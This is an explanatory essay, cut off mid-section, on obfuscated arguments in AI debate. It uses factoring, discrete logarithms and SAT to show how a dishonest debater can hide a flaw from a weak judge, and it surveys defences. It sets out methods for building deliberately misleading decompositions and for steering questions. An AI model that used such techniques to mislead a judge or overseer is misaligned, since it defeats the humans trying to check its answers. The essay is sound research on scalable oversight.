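# Worst-case and average-case hardness of obfuscated arguments in AI debate

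## Debate, hidden flaws and two meanings of "hard"

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a way to train models in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a model rewarded only for winning debates would learn to give true answers, because every lie would give its opponent something to attack. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they left experiments to determine where that holds.

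A dishonest debater can sometimes defend a false claim with an argument that certainly contains a mistake, but one that nobody, including the debater, can find. How much this matters depends on how many questions allow such arguments and on who picks the questions. The relevant distinction comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, which separates problems that are hard in the worst case from problems that are hard on average.

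### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues' paper uses the example of choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, so the debaters don't have to list every consideration.

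All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and a debate follows one path down it. Beth Barnes, who tested debate by having people play the debaters, described it to the interviewer Daniel Filan as a search in which one debater has a tree of claims in mind and the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge can trust the whole tree, but only if the second debater is good at finding flaws. Barnes said that a transcript is evidence only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered.

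In the recursive form of debate, Alice divides her claim into subclaims that she says together settle it. This division is her decomposition. Bob disputes one subclaim, which becomes the new topic, and Alice divides it in turn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A human can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, having read almost none of the code.

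### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

Irving and colleagues also analysed debate mathematically, replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If an AI can give it a proof to check, it can answer questions in the class NP. Debate adds more turns, so that Alice wins if she has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until the judge rules in her favour. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right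 answer.

Counting primes shows how debate lets a weak judge check a claim it could not check alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^200, and also how many lie below the halfway point. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 200 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether the last number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

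*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduced the judge's work further. It proved that for problems of essentially this class, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In one of its constructions, Alice writes out every intermediate value of a computation and Bob points to one wrong step. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

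The theorem assumes optimal play, which can take more time than any real debater has. If Alice's total of primes is off by one, both halves look equally plausible, and Bob seems to have no way to choose between them except to count. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10^30 steps here. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. In their conclusion, Irving and colleagues listed computationally unlimited debaters and error-free judges among the simplifications that later theory should remove.

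*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a hope for debate that doesn't require debaters with unlimited power. A trained model might have internal shortcuts to an answer whose full justification, in steps a person could follow, is astronomically long. Debate would let the model unpack only the parts under dispute. Barnes and Christiano came to think this too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, they wrote, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are the claims for which someone can write out a complete proof of manageable length that a judge with access to random numbers can check. This is a significant limit because people can't write out most of what they know. An expert, they point out, is often justified in being 90 percent confident of something without being able to produce, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could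 verify line by line.

### One flaw among a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano named this failure "obfuscated arguments." An obfuscated argument is a decomposition of a false claim that contains a flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, though both may know it exists.

In an invented example, Alice claims that a bridge design will survive a century of storms, and offers an argument of 1,000 steps, every one of which has to hold. The claim is false and exactly one step is wrong. Bob knows from long experience with bridges that the claim is false, but he can't turn that experience into an argument for the judge, and no step looks worse to him than any other. He and the judge have time to check 20 steps picked at random. The chance that the wrong step is among them is 2 percent. In the other 98 percent of such debates, the judge sees 20 correct steps and hears Bob insist that there is a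 flaw he can't locate. They would have to check 500 steps, half the argument, for an even chance of finding it.

If the judge distrusts long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, honest debaters lose too. A true claim may need a thousand steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest Bob can say of it exactly what the honest Bob said of the bridge. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when people debated physics questions, and found no general way for a judge to tell the two situations apart.

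A debater can also construct such arguments deliberately, at least in formal logic. Barnes and Christiano's construction works roughly as follows. Alice wants to defend a false claim X. She picks an unrelated proposition B that is about as likely to be true as false, and replaces X with two subclaims: "if B, then X", and "if the first subclaim holds, then X". Together they imply X. Since X is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false. Bob can tell which only by settling B. Alice then splits each subclaim in the same way, using a new proposition each time. A true subclaim splits into two true ones, and a false one splits into one true and one false, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 subclaims, of which one is false. Alice needs enough propositions that Bob can't settle. In an ordinary subject, she also needs subclaims that sound like something an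 honest person would say, which depends more on the topic and her skill than on logic.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

In these examples, finding the flaw is hard, though the question itself may be easy. The damaging cases are those where both debaters know the right answer and the judge still can't get it from them. The example of counting primes below 2^200 shows a different kind of failure, because neither debater knew the answer.

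Finding the flaw is worst-case hard if every efficient method fails on at least some questions, however rare. It is average-case hard if every efficient method fails on a substantial share of questions drawn from a stated distribution μ, which gives the probability of each question coming up in training or use. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines a distributional problem as a problem paired with a distribution over its inputs.

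"Hard on average" has meaning only relative to a distribution μ over questions. Suppose a million questions could come up, and on 1,000 of them a dishonest debater can hide a flaw permanently. If every question is equally likely, an honest debater meets one of those 1,000 questions 0.1 percent of the time. If μ instead puts half its weight on them, the figure is 50 percent, even though the questions and debaters are the same. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) gives an extreme example, in which each input x has a weight of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Under that distribution, an algorithm's average running time is as bad as its worst, up to a constant factor. Computational Complexity (2004), a blog on the theory of computing, explains that this is because a small set of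 worst-case inputs has a short description and so receives a lot of weight.

Even with μ fixed, an algorithm's mean running time can be polynomial on one type of machine and exponential on another. Bogdanov and Trevisan consider an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, where it takes 2^n. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the slow one adds one step to the mean. On a different type of machine that squares all the running times, the same input adds 2^n steps. The standard definition, due to Leonid Levin, therefore allows slow inputs but requires them to be rarer the slower they are. The probability of needing more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by T^c, for some constant c above zero.

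Nobody has shown that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. Bogdanov and Trevisan list as a major open question whether P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture about worst-case hardness, implies that some NP problem is hard on average, and they review results showing that certain proof techniques can't establish it. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named the possibilities in 1995. In Heuristica, as Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) summarises it, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Pessiland, people can easily produce hard problems, but not hard problems whose solutions they know. The actual world may fit neither description very well. Computational Complexity (2024) observes that we can solve the NP problems that come up in practice, while cryptography, which depends on problems that are hard on average, remains unbroken.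 Even within one class, the problems that come up in practice can differ greatly from those designed to be hard.

### Soundness, completeness and two uses of "every"

A debate protocol needs two properties to work. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim loses to an honest opponent. Completeness means that a debater defending a true claim can win by arguing honestly. An obfuscated argument undermines soundness because it lets a false claim stand. It also threatens completeness, because a judge who responds by rejecting long arguments will reject honest ones too.

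In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c, which is above one half, and a false claim with probability at most s, which is below one half. Their definition fixes one honest strategy for each side in advance, and these limits must hold for every question and against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. They achieve this with honest debaters that run in polynomial time, but the debaters have to write out the full argument, which gives up the main saving of recursive debate.

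A debate protocol can work against every opponent without working on every question, and vice versa. The 2025 protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation* keeps recursion, and its soundness theorem covers every opponent from a given class, but only on average over questions drawn from μ. The honest side may also tailor its strategy to the opponent it faces. Completeness requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities given to its subclaims. Suppose this guarantee means that the honest debater wins on 99 percent of questions. The remaining 1 percent could be unimportant, or they could be the questions on which someone most wants to mislead the judge. Conversely, a debater might win on every question in a test set against one opponent, then lose to the next opponent on half of them.

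### Existence, frequency and steering

A claim that debate "fails on hard questions" could mean several things. It could mean that such questions exist, which a single example proves. It could mean that they are common among the questions people would ask anyway, which requires evidence about a particular distribution μ. Or it could mean that an adversary can find or create them on demand, in which case their natural frequency hardly matters. An adversary in debate also needs less than a cryptographer, who wants a hard problem whose solution she knows. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw in her argument is.

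Steering means moving a debate toward questions, answers or decompositions on which an honest debater can't find the flaw. In the software example, an adversary who steers by question chooses which changes to propose for review, and picks those whose faults are hard to trace. An adversary who steers by answer takes the question as given, but a task like "write a change that speeds up this program" may have thousands of possible answers, and she can submit one whose defect nobody can locate. An adversary who steers by decomposition can do so even when the question and answer are both fixed. She chooses how to divide up the argument for the program's safety, for example by module or by range of input, so that the one fault is spread where Bob can't find it.

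In the usual set-up, the question is drawn at random from μ, and Alice then chooses both the answer and the decomposition. A guarantee against every opponent covers these choices because they are part of her strategy, even if the guarantee holds only on average over μ. It doesn't apply if she can influence which questions come up, because the questions then no longer follow μ. A survey of natural questions leaves a different gap. Even if it finds that almost every question people ask has some argument that is easy to check, Alice doesn't have to use that argument.

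## Questions about numbers: factoring, primality and discrete logarithms

A person can be certain that a number has factors without knowing what they are. Barnes and Christiano used such a number to illustrate obfuscated arguments, and later work has repeatedly used the same example. Mathematicians also know how common such numbers are, so the example is useful for seeing how much depends on the question distribution.

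### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, which RSA Laboratories published as a challenge to find those primes. The RSA encryption system relies on such numbers because multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (meaning factors other than itself). Bob, the honest debater, runs a test that shows the number is composite, and proves that the test is reliable. Such tests can show that a number is composite without looking for its factors. One of the simplest uses a theorem of Fermat's: if x is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(x−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. For x = 91, 2^90 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. For a 617-digit number,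 the same calculation takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The Miller-Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, refines this idea to also detect composite numbers that pass Fermat's test.

Alice defends the false answer with two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. She picks X so that the debaters find the two claims about equally credible. Bob knows that at least one is false, but not which. If he could tell for any X, he could factor the number by finding which half of the range holds the smaller factor, discarding the other half, and repeating. The smaller factor is below the square root of RSA-2048, so it has at most 1,024 binary digits, and about a thousand repetitions would find it.

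If X is the square root itself, however, one prime lies below it and the other above, so both claims are false and Bob can safely attack either one. In the next round, Alice splits the numbers below the square root into two ranges. Only one of the primes is in those ranges, so exactly one of her new claims is false, and Bob can't tell which.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice splits the numbers from 1 to x into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob picks an interval, Alice splits it into q smaller ones, and so on for d rounds. If Bob picks at random, he finds a flaw in about one of every q^d debates, so training would need about q^d debates before the honest side caught one lie. With two intervals per round and a thousand rounds, q^d has 302 digits.

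As in the bridge example, Alice can turn Bob's complaint against him and say that some step of his proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. But Barnes and Christiano didn't believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Bob can explain to the judge that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. A failed search for errors is therefore good evidence that his proof has none, while a failed search for factors in Alice's intervals is very little evidence that there are none. The judge could learn to reject arguments of her type. A reader of their post asked why the judge can't simply check every step of Bob's proof. In this example the judge can, because Fermat's theorem takes about half a page to prove and the rest is calculation. Barnes and Christiano were worried about subjects where the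 honest argument is also long and looks much like the dishonest one. They added that even mathematicians have believed faulty proofs for years.

### The same lie about other numbers

Suppose the debate is instead about a 617-digit number picked at random, and Alice again claims that it has no factors. Half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2. A third of the rest are divisible by 3, and a fifth of what then remains by 5. Multiplying (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to a bound z gives the share of large numbers that have no prime factor up to z. Mertens' theorem approximates this product as

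0.5615 / ln z.

For z = 1,000,000 the logarithm is 13.8, so about 4 percent of the numbers have no prime factor below z. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a computer can try them all almost instantly, so Bob finds a factor by trial division in about 96 percent of debates. If he finds 7,919, for example, he knows which of Alice's claims is false in every round, however she splits the range. He keeps choosing the part that contains 7,919 until the only remaining dispute is whether it divides the number, which the judge checks with one division.

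Alice is right about a few numbers in the other 4 percent, since roughly one in 1,400 numbers of this length is prime. Bob can shrink the rest by searching further, but the share falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of z. Searching up to a trillion means trying about 38 billion primes and only halves the share, to 2 percent.

Trial division up to a million, however, never finds a factor of a number from an RSA key, because the software that makes the key multiplies two random primes, each about half as long as the result. Only about 3 in 10 million numbers with 2,048 binary digits are products of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each, so a random draw will almost never produce one. But these are the only numbers an AI will see if its task is to audit RSA keys.

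Cryptographers choose this distribution because they need problems that are hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that encryption and digital signatures both require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is a leading candidate. Worst-case hardness is not enough, and Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, recall the disappointment with the knapsack problem, which asks for a subset of given numbers that adds up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, so it should be hard on some inputs, but its NP-completeness turned out to be misleading evidence that codes built on it were secure.

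The 96 percent also depends on which lie Alice tells. Suppose x is still random, but the question is "what are the prime factors of x?" Alice divides out every factor below a million and claims that the large number left over is prime. For 617-digit numbers this is true less than 2 percent of the time. In nearly every other case the leftover number is composite but has no factor below a million. Bob can run Miller-Rabin and know that Alice is lying, but he has to search further for a factor. By Mertens' formula, about half of the leftover numbers have a factor below a trillion, and about 80 percent have one below 10^30, which methods better than trial division can find. Suppose Bob finds every factor below 10^30 and none above it. Then on nearly a fifth of all x, he knows Alice is lying but can't find a factor, as with RSA-2048. His only remaining defence is again to ignore her intervals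 and show the judge Fermat's calculation. Without that defence, changing the question raises the share of numbers on which Alice can hide a flaw from under 1 percent to nearly 20 percent, even though the distribution μ is the same. If Bob gives up at a million, the share rises from about 4 percent to about 98 percent.

### Lemmas that a debater can recognise as false

Bob's defence rests on a proof, and a dishonest debater might also try to hide a flaw in such a proof. Suppose Alice wants to show that a faulty primality test never makes a mistake. The test divides 2^(x−1) by x and declares x prime whenever the remainder is 1. Her argument has to include a false lemma, for instance that only primes leave a remainder of 1. A number theorist doesn't need to search for the error, because she knows that some composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1, the smallest being 341, which is 11 × 31.

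Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol of that name, Barnes wrote that apart from the length of the arguments, the main difference between the two examples is whether the debaters' understanding helps them locate a flaw. In the primality example, the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. The argument follows the structure of what they understand, so if it contained a flaw, they would know which branch to look in. In the RSA-2048 example, their reason for believing that the number is composite has nothing to do with intervals, so it doesn't help them choose one. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could tell these situations apart, so that a judge could trust some long, honest arguments that would collapse if any one step failed.

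In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Barnes had similarly suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in particular circumstances, and that people might be able to learn to identify those circumstances. To hide a flaw, a debater has to spread a small chance of error over many subclaims. Intervals make this easy, but Barnes thought it might be hard in many other subjects, and that people might be able to know this. She proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing and, if that proved difficult, working out why.

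Barnes also gave a reason for doubt. A model learns much of what it knows from many examples, and that knowledge may have no chain of lemmas to inspect. She thought that even with a model that has learned to translate from text in only one language, it might be hard to construct a lie that didn't soon contradict itself. By 2025 she found it plausible that her general recipe for obfuscated arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised, though this remains a conjecture.

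Brown-Cohen replied to her 2024 comment that a weak kind of obfuscation is probably common. It appears whenever the task is to find the best of something. For example, Alice might have an hour to plan a delivery route through 200 towns. She offers a route of 4,120 kilometres and claims that none is shorter, though she suspects that she could find a shorter one with more work. Bob can't refute her in an hour, but in two hours he finds a route of 4,070 kilometres. Brown-Cohen suggested varying which debater gets more resources and checking whether the answer flips.

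Extra time doesn't help in the same way with RSA-2048. Bob can search ten times as long and still have nothing to show the judge, because a wrong candidate can't be partly correct. Brown-Cohen described an "extremely wide gap" between having nothing and having a prime factor. He said that ruling out serious obfuscation would require showing that gaps this wide only occur with extra structure that an honest debater can exploit. Two kinds of structure are known for problems of this sort. One connects the hardness of different questions, and the other lets a debater make up new questions whose answers he already knows.

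### Discrete logarithms, where hard cases can't be rare

The discrete logarithm of a non-zero remainder h is the exponent k for which g^k leaves remainder h when divided by a prime modulus p. The base g is a number whose powers leave every non-zero remainder. With modulus 11 and base 2, the discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 2^6 = 64 leaves remainder 9. With a modulus this small, one can find k by listing all ten powers. When p has hundreds of digits, computing the remainder from k is still quick, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding k from the remainder.

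Alice can tell the same sort of lie as before. She claims that no exponent in the lower half of the range gives h, and that no exponent in the upper half does either. Both debaters know that every h has exactly one logarithm in the range, so exactly one of her claims is false. An opponent who could always tell which claim is false could find k by repeatedly halving the range.

Most random numbers have a small factor, which could reassure Bob about factoring. He has no similar reassurance about discrete logarithms when the modulus and base are fixed. Suppose he has a program that finds the logarithm for only 1 percent of remainders, and the h in this debate isn't one of them. He picks a random exponent r and multiplies h by g^r. The result is g^(k+r), which is equally likely to be any non-zero remainder because r is random. So the program has a 1 percent chance of finding its logarithm, whatever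 h is. When it succeeds, Bob subtracts r to get k, which he can check by computing g^k. If it fails, he tries another r, and about 460 attempts give him a 99 percent chance of success.

In the small example, suppose the program works for 8 but not for 9, and Bob picks r = 7. Since 2^7 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, he computes 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves 8. The program returns 3 as the logarithm of 8, and Bob subtracts r to get 3 − 7 = −4. The powers of 2 repeat every ten steps modulo 11, so −4 is equivalent to 6, which is the logarithm of 9.

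Complexity theorists call a problem random self-reducible if one can turn any instance into random instances in this way and recover the answer. For discrete logarithms with a fixed modulus, this means an efficient method for solving a fair share of instances yields an efficient method for solving all of them. If even one h defeats every efficient method, then every efficient method fails on nearly all h. So if Alice can hide the flaw for some h because finding k is infeasible, she can hide it for almost any random h. The argument from rarity, which worked for 96 percent of random numbers in the factoring example, does not work here.

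Other problems used in cryptography share this property. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) lists the RSA problem (recovering a message from its encrypted form) and quadratic residuosity (deciding whether a number is the remainder of a perfect square). Outside cryptography, the list includes computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products similar to the determinant. Factoring isn't on the list, and nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary number into random numbers whose factors would reveal the original number's factors.

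Even for discrete logarithms, Levin and Venkatesan point out that the argument randomises h but not the modulus, so it can't show that hardness for one modulus implies hardness for another. Some moduli are easy. If p − 1 is a product of small primes, one can find k modulo each of them separately and combine the results. Rarity could therefore still matter if μ ranges over many moduli, and an Alice who can steer would pick a modulus without this weakness. Levin and Venkatesan also cite a result for elliptic curves, another common setting for discrete logarithms, that extends the argument from one curve to all curves with the same number of points.

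Random self-reducibility also doesn't prove that any problem is hard. It links the average case to the worst case, and Levin and Venkatesan warn that problems of this type may all turn out to be easy on average. The technique is also unlikely to extend to every hard problem. In the reductions described here, the random instances don't depend on the answers to earlier ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan report a result by Feigenbaum and Fortnow that, under standard assumptions, no reduction of this kind exists for NP-complete problems, which include satisfiability.

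### Challenging a copy of Alice with a related number

Bob can't factor RSA-2048, but he can easily make similar numbers whose factors he knows because he chose them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes using this against an obfuscating opponent.

The proposal instead faults Alice for making claims she has no grounds for. In its model, a debater can answer a question with yes, no or "I don't know". When Alice claims that an interval contains no factor of RSA-2048, the truthful answer would be "I don't know", even though most of her claims are correct. Bob may be able to show that she has no grounds for any of them without finding the interval where she is wrong.

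Bob picks two secret primes p′ and q′ of the right size and multiplies them to get y. He then gives y to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, and asks it the same kind of question about intervals. If the copy claims that no interval contains a factor of y, Bob names the one that contains p′ and wins. In each round of the full protocol, Bob can either dispute a step of Alice's argument or ask the copy a question of his own. If the copy fails his question, he may continue the debate on that question, where he has the advantage. If the copy passes, he has to dispute a step of the original argument.

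For this to work, Bob must be able to produce questions together with secret information that lets him answer them, which the post calls a trapdoor. Alice must also be unable to tell his questions from the ones that come up in actual debates. If he picks his primes from even a slightly different distribution, the copy might notice and answer "I don't know" only to his questions.

Not every hard problem lets Bob plant an answer. The post gives the example of a proof-of-work puzzle, the kind that Bitcoin miners solve. It uses a hash function, whose input is infeasible to recover from its output. Given a string x, the solver has to find a string w such that hashing the two together produces a target value. If the target is fixed in advance, Bob can't make up a puzzle with a known solution, because finding even one matching pair is hard. But if the target is part of the puzzle, he can pick x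 and w at random, hash them and use the output as the target. Factoring resembles this second version, since Bob picks the primes first and accepts whatever product comes out.

A commenter raised the more basic objection that Alice could just answer "I don't know". The copy can tell that it doesn't know the factors of y, so it has no reason to bluff. That answer doesn't prove that the original Alice was bluffing about x, because she might have special information about x. If she had made x by multiplying two primes, she would know its factors, but her copy still wouldn't know those of y. Counting "I don't know" against her would therefore punish an honest Alice who has such information, while ignoring it would let a dishonest Alice off, since her copy could truthfully give that answer whenever Bob asks.

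An honest debater could lose when x is prime. Alice runs a primality test and can then correctly say that any given interval contains no factor of x. A dishonest Bob gives a copy of Alice a product of two secret primes that has the same length as x, and asks questions with the same wording. The copy can't answer them. If the judge treated this as a sign of bluffing, Alice would lose a debate about a true claim. The challenge is fair only if someone can prove that the two questions are equally hard for anyone with an honest claim to know the answer.

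Questions that look alike often aren't equally hard, which causes a problem for one way of guaranteeing that Bob can always plant answers. The post considers assuming that each type of question comes up about as often as its negation, so that Bob could pick a possible solution at random and ask whichever version it satisfies. Computers can quickly determine whether a network has a route between two points that is at most k steps long and never visits a point twice. But if "at most" is changed to "more than", the question becomes NP-hard. Under this assumption, a debater who could answer every question of the original type would also have to answer questions that nobody can solve efficiently.

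One of the post's authors conceded the commenter's point. Repeated "I don't know" answers would count as evidence only if an argument linked the difficulty of the two problems, and the author didn't know how to state such an assumption usefully.

For discrete logarithms with a fixed modulus, random self-reducibility provides much of that link. Bob picks a secret r and asks the copy about g^r, which is equally likely to be any remainder. If the copy keeps failing on such questions, Alice has no general method, because a method that worked for every h would work on these too. She could still have special information about the h in dispute, for instance because she picked its exponent herself, but then she could state the exponent and the judge could check it with one calculation. Nobody has a comparable proof for factoring, so when the copy answers "I don't know" about y, Bob still can't tell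 what Alice knows about x.

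## Logical satisfiability: ordinary, random and targeted instances

For discrete logarithms with a fixed modulus, an average instance is as hard as the worst one. Nobody has proved anything similar for satisfiability, or SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A method that solved every SAT instance efficiently could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, so most researchers doubt that one exists. Engineers nevertheless solve SAT instances with millions of variables, though no existing program can solve some instances with a few hundred.

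A SAT instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Suppose someone is arranging a meeting. Ann or Ben has to attend, Ann will come only if Carla does, and Ben and Carla refuse to be in the same room. If a, b and c stand for "Ann attends" and so on, the conditions are

(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or not c).

Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in it is a literal. A solution sets every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true literal. This formula has two solutions: Ann and Carla meet without Ben, or Ben comes alone. One can find them by trying all eight combinations of the three variables. A formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 combinations, which is too many to try, but checking a proposed solution is still quick.

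### Industrial formulas

Many large formulas come from checking computer hardware. In bounded model checking, an engineer asks whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state after K steps. Software turns this question into a formula containing one copy of the circuit's logic for each step, and a solution describes a sequence of steps that leads to the forbidden state. If the formula has no solution, the circuit cannot reach that state after K steps.

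*SAT Solvers* (2009), a blog post, recounts a workshop at which Ed Clarke, who spent decades on hardware verification, and others said that their solvers easily handle every instance that arises naturally. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*. They took 766 circuits from a standard benchmark, generated formulas for up to 100 steps of each, and timed a modern solver with some optional features turned off. Solving time grew in proportion to the formula's size for 333 circuits, faster but still polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The other 17 gave too few data points to classify. These classifications come from fitting curves to the timings, so they may not hold for longer formulas.

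Like most modern solvers, this one uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). It guesses the value of a variable, works out what the clauses then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause recording which guesses clashed, then backs up. Zhang and colleagues also tried an older type of solver that backs up without recording anything, and found only 169 linear families and 236 exponential ones. Learning from contradictions helps a great deal, but about a fifth of the circuits still become too hard for the CDCL solver as the number of steps grows.

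In the 2026 SAT Competition, the winning sequential solver solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), whose researchers took part. The organisers had planned to use between 300 and 600 problems (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). The best parallel solver solved 300 problems with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds per problem, which is five times as much processor time.

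Nobody can yet say in advance which circuits will be easy. The linear and exponential families have about the same ratio of clauses to variables and about the same modularity, which measures how far a formula divides into clusters of variables with few links between them. Modularity had looked promising as an explanation because *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that it was high in industrial formulas and very low in random ones. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) suggested that modularity may not be adequate by itself, and that probably no single explanation is.

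Another candidate is treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables one has to track at once when working through a formula in the best order. Zhang and colleagues describe it as small for all their formulas, so an algorithm built around it should be fast on every circuit. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) gives formulas from bounded model checking as an example with large treewidth that are still easy for solvers. The two papers share an author, and it isn't clear how to reconcile them, but on either account treewidth doesn't separate the easy circuits from the hard ones.

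Singh and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call a proofdoor. Imagine a solver working through a circuit's steps in order. After step 10, all that matters for the later steps is which states the circuit could be in, so a summary of those states can replace everything the solver worked out about the first ten steps. Singh and colleagues proved that if the summaries are short, the formula has a short proof that no solution exists. Its length is at most proportional to

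n · 3^(w+s) · K · c,

where n is the number of variables, K the number of chunks (here, steps), c the largest number of clauses in a summary, s the number of clauses of the previous summary on which each new one depends, and w a measure of how tangled each chunk is. If w and s grow no faster than the logarithm of n, then 3^(w+s) is only a power of n, and the whole bound is polynomial.

The measurements fit this theory fairly well. On the easy circuits, the summaries that Zhang and colleagues computed usually stayed the same size from step to step, while on most of the hard ones they grew exponentially. It is less certain that the solver built up the summaries in order. When the summaries were computed one way, it did so for 41 of the 48 linear families where the test finished, but also for 3 of the 4 exponential ones, and the test ran out of time on another 24 exponential families. The theorem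 about solvers also assumes an idealised solver that always makes good guesses. As *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) points out, a real solver may not be able to find a short proof just because one exists. Engineers also cannot use proofdoors to sort circuits beforehand, because finding a small one is NP-hard.

Zhang and colleagues then scrambled the easy formulas by shuffling the clauses and literals and occasionally swapping a variable with its negation. None of these changes affects whether a solution exists. Solving time rose by 738 percent on average, and for many families of formulas it no longer scaled linearly. Malik and Zhang (2009) wrote that SAT solvers exploit "the non-adversarial nature of practical instances". A dishonest debater, unlike a circuit designer, has a reason to present a formula in an awkward order.

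### Random formulas and a debate without a planted secret

A random k-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses, each made of k literals picked at random. What matters most is the density α = m/n, the number of clauses per variable. A given assignment fails a random clause only if all k literals come out false, which has probability 2^(−k). The expected number of solutions is therefore

2^n · (1 − 2^(−k))^(αn).

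This falls below one when α exceeds about 2^k ln 2. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (Bresler and Huang, 2021) reviews earlier results showing that, for large k, solutions vanish at a density only slightly lower than this. Below that density, a random formula almost certainly has a solution, but the best efficient algorithm with a proven guarantee, Fix, only finds solutions up to a density of about 2^k ln k / k. For k = 20, ignoring small corrections, Fix stops at about 157,000 clauses per variable and solutions vanish at about 727,000.

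Suppose someone draws a random formula between these two densities, with k = 20, 1,000 variables and half the density at which solutions vanish. Its expected number of solutions is 2^500, and both debaters know that it almost certainly has at least one. Alice claims that it has none. She divides this into two claims, that no solution has x1 = 0 and that none has x1 = 1. Bob disputes one of them, say the second, and Alice divides it in the same way by the value of x2. After 1,000 rounds every variable has a value, and the judge checks whether the resulting assignment satisfies every clause. If it does, Bob wins.

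At first, solutions exist on both sides, so both of Alice's claims are false and Bob can safely dispute either. But if he guesses at random, the expected number of remaining solutions halves every round. After 520 rounds it is 2^(−20), so the chance that any solution remains is at most about one in a million. If none remains, Bob disputed a true claim in some earlier round, and everything Alice said after that was also true. The final assignment then violates a clause, and the judge rules for Alice even though her original claim was false.

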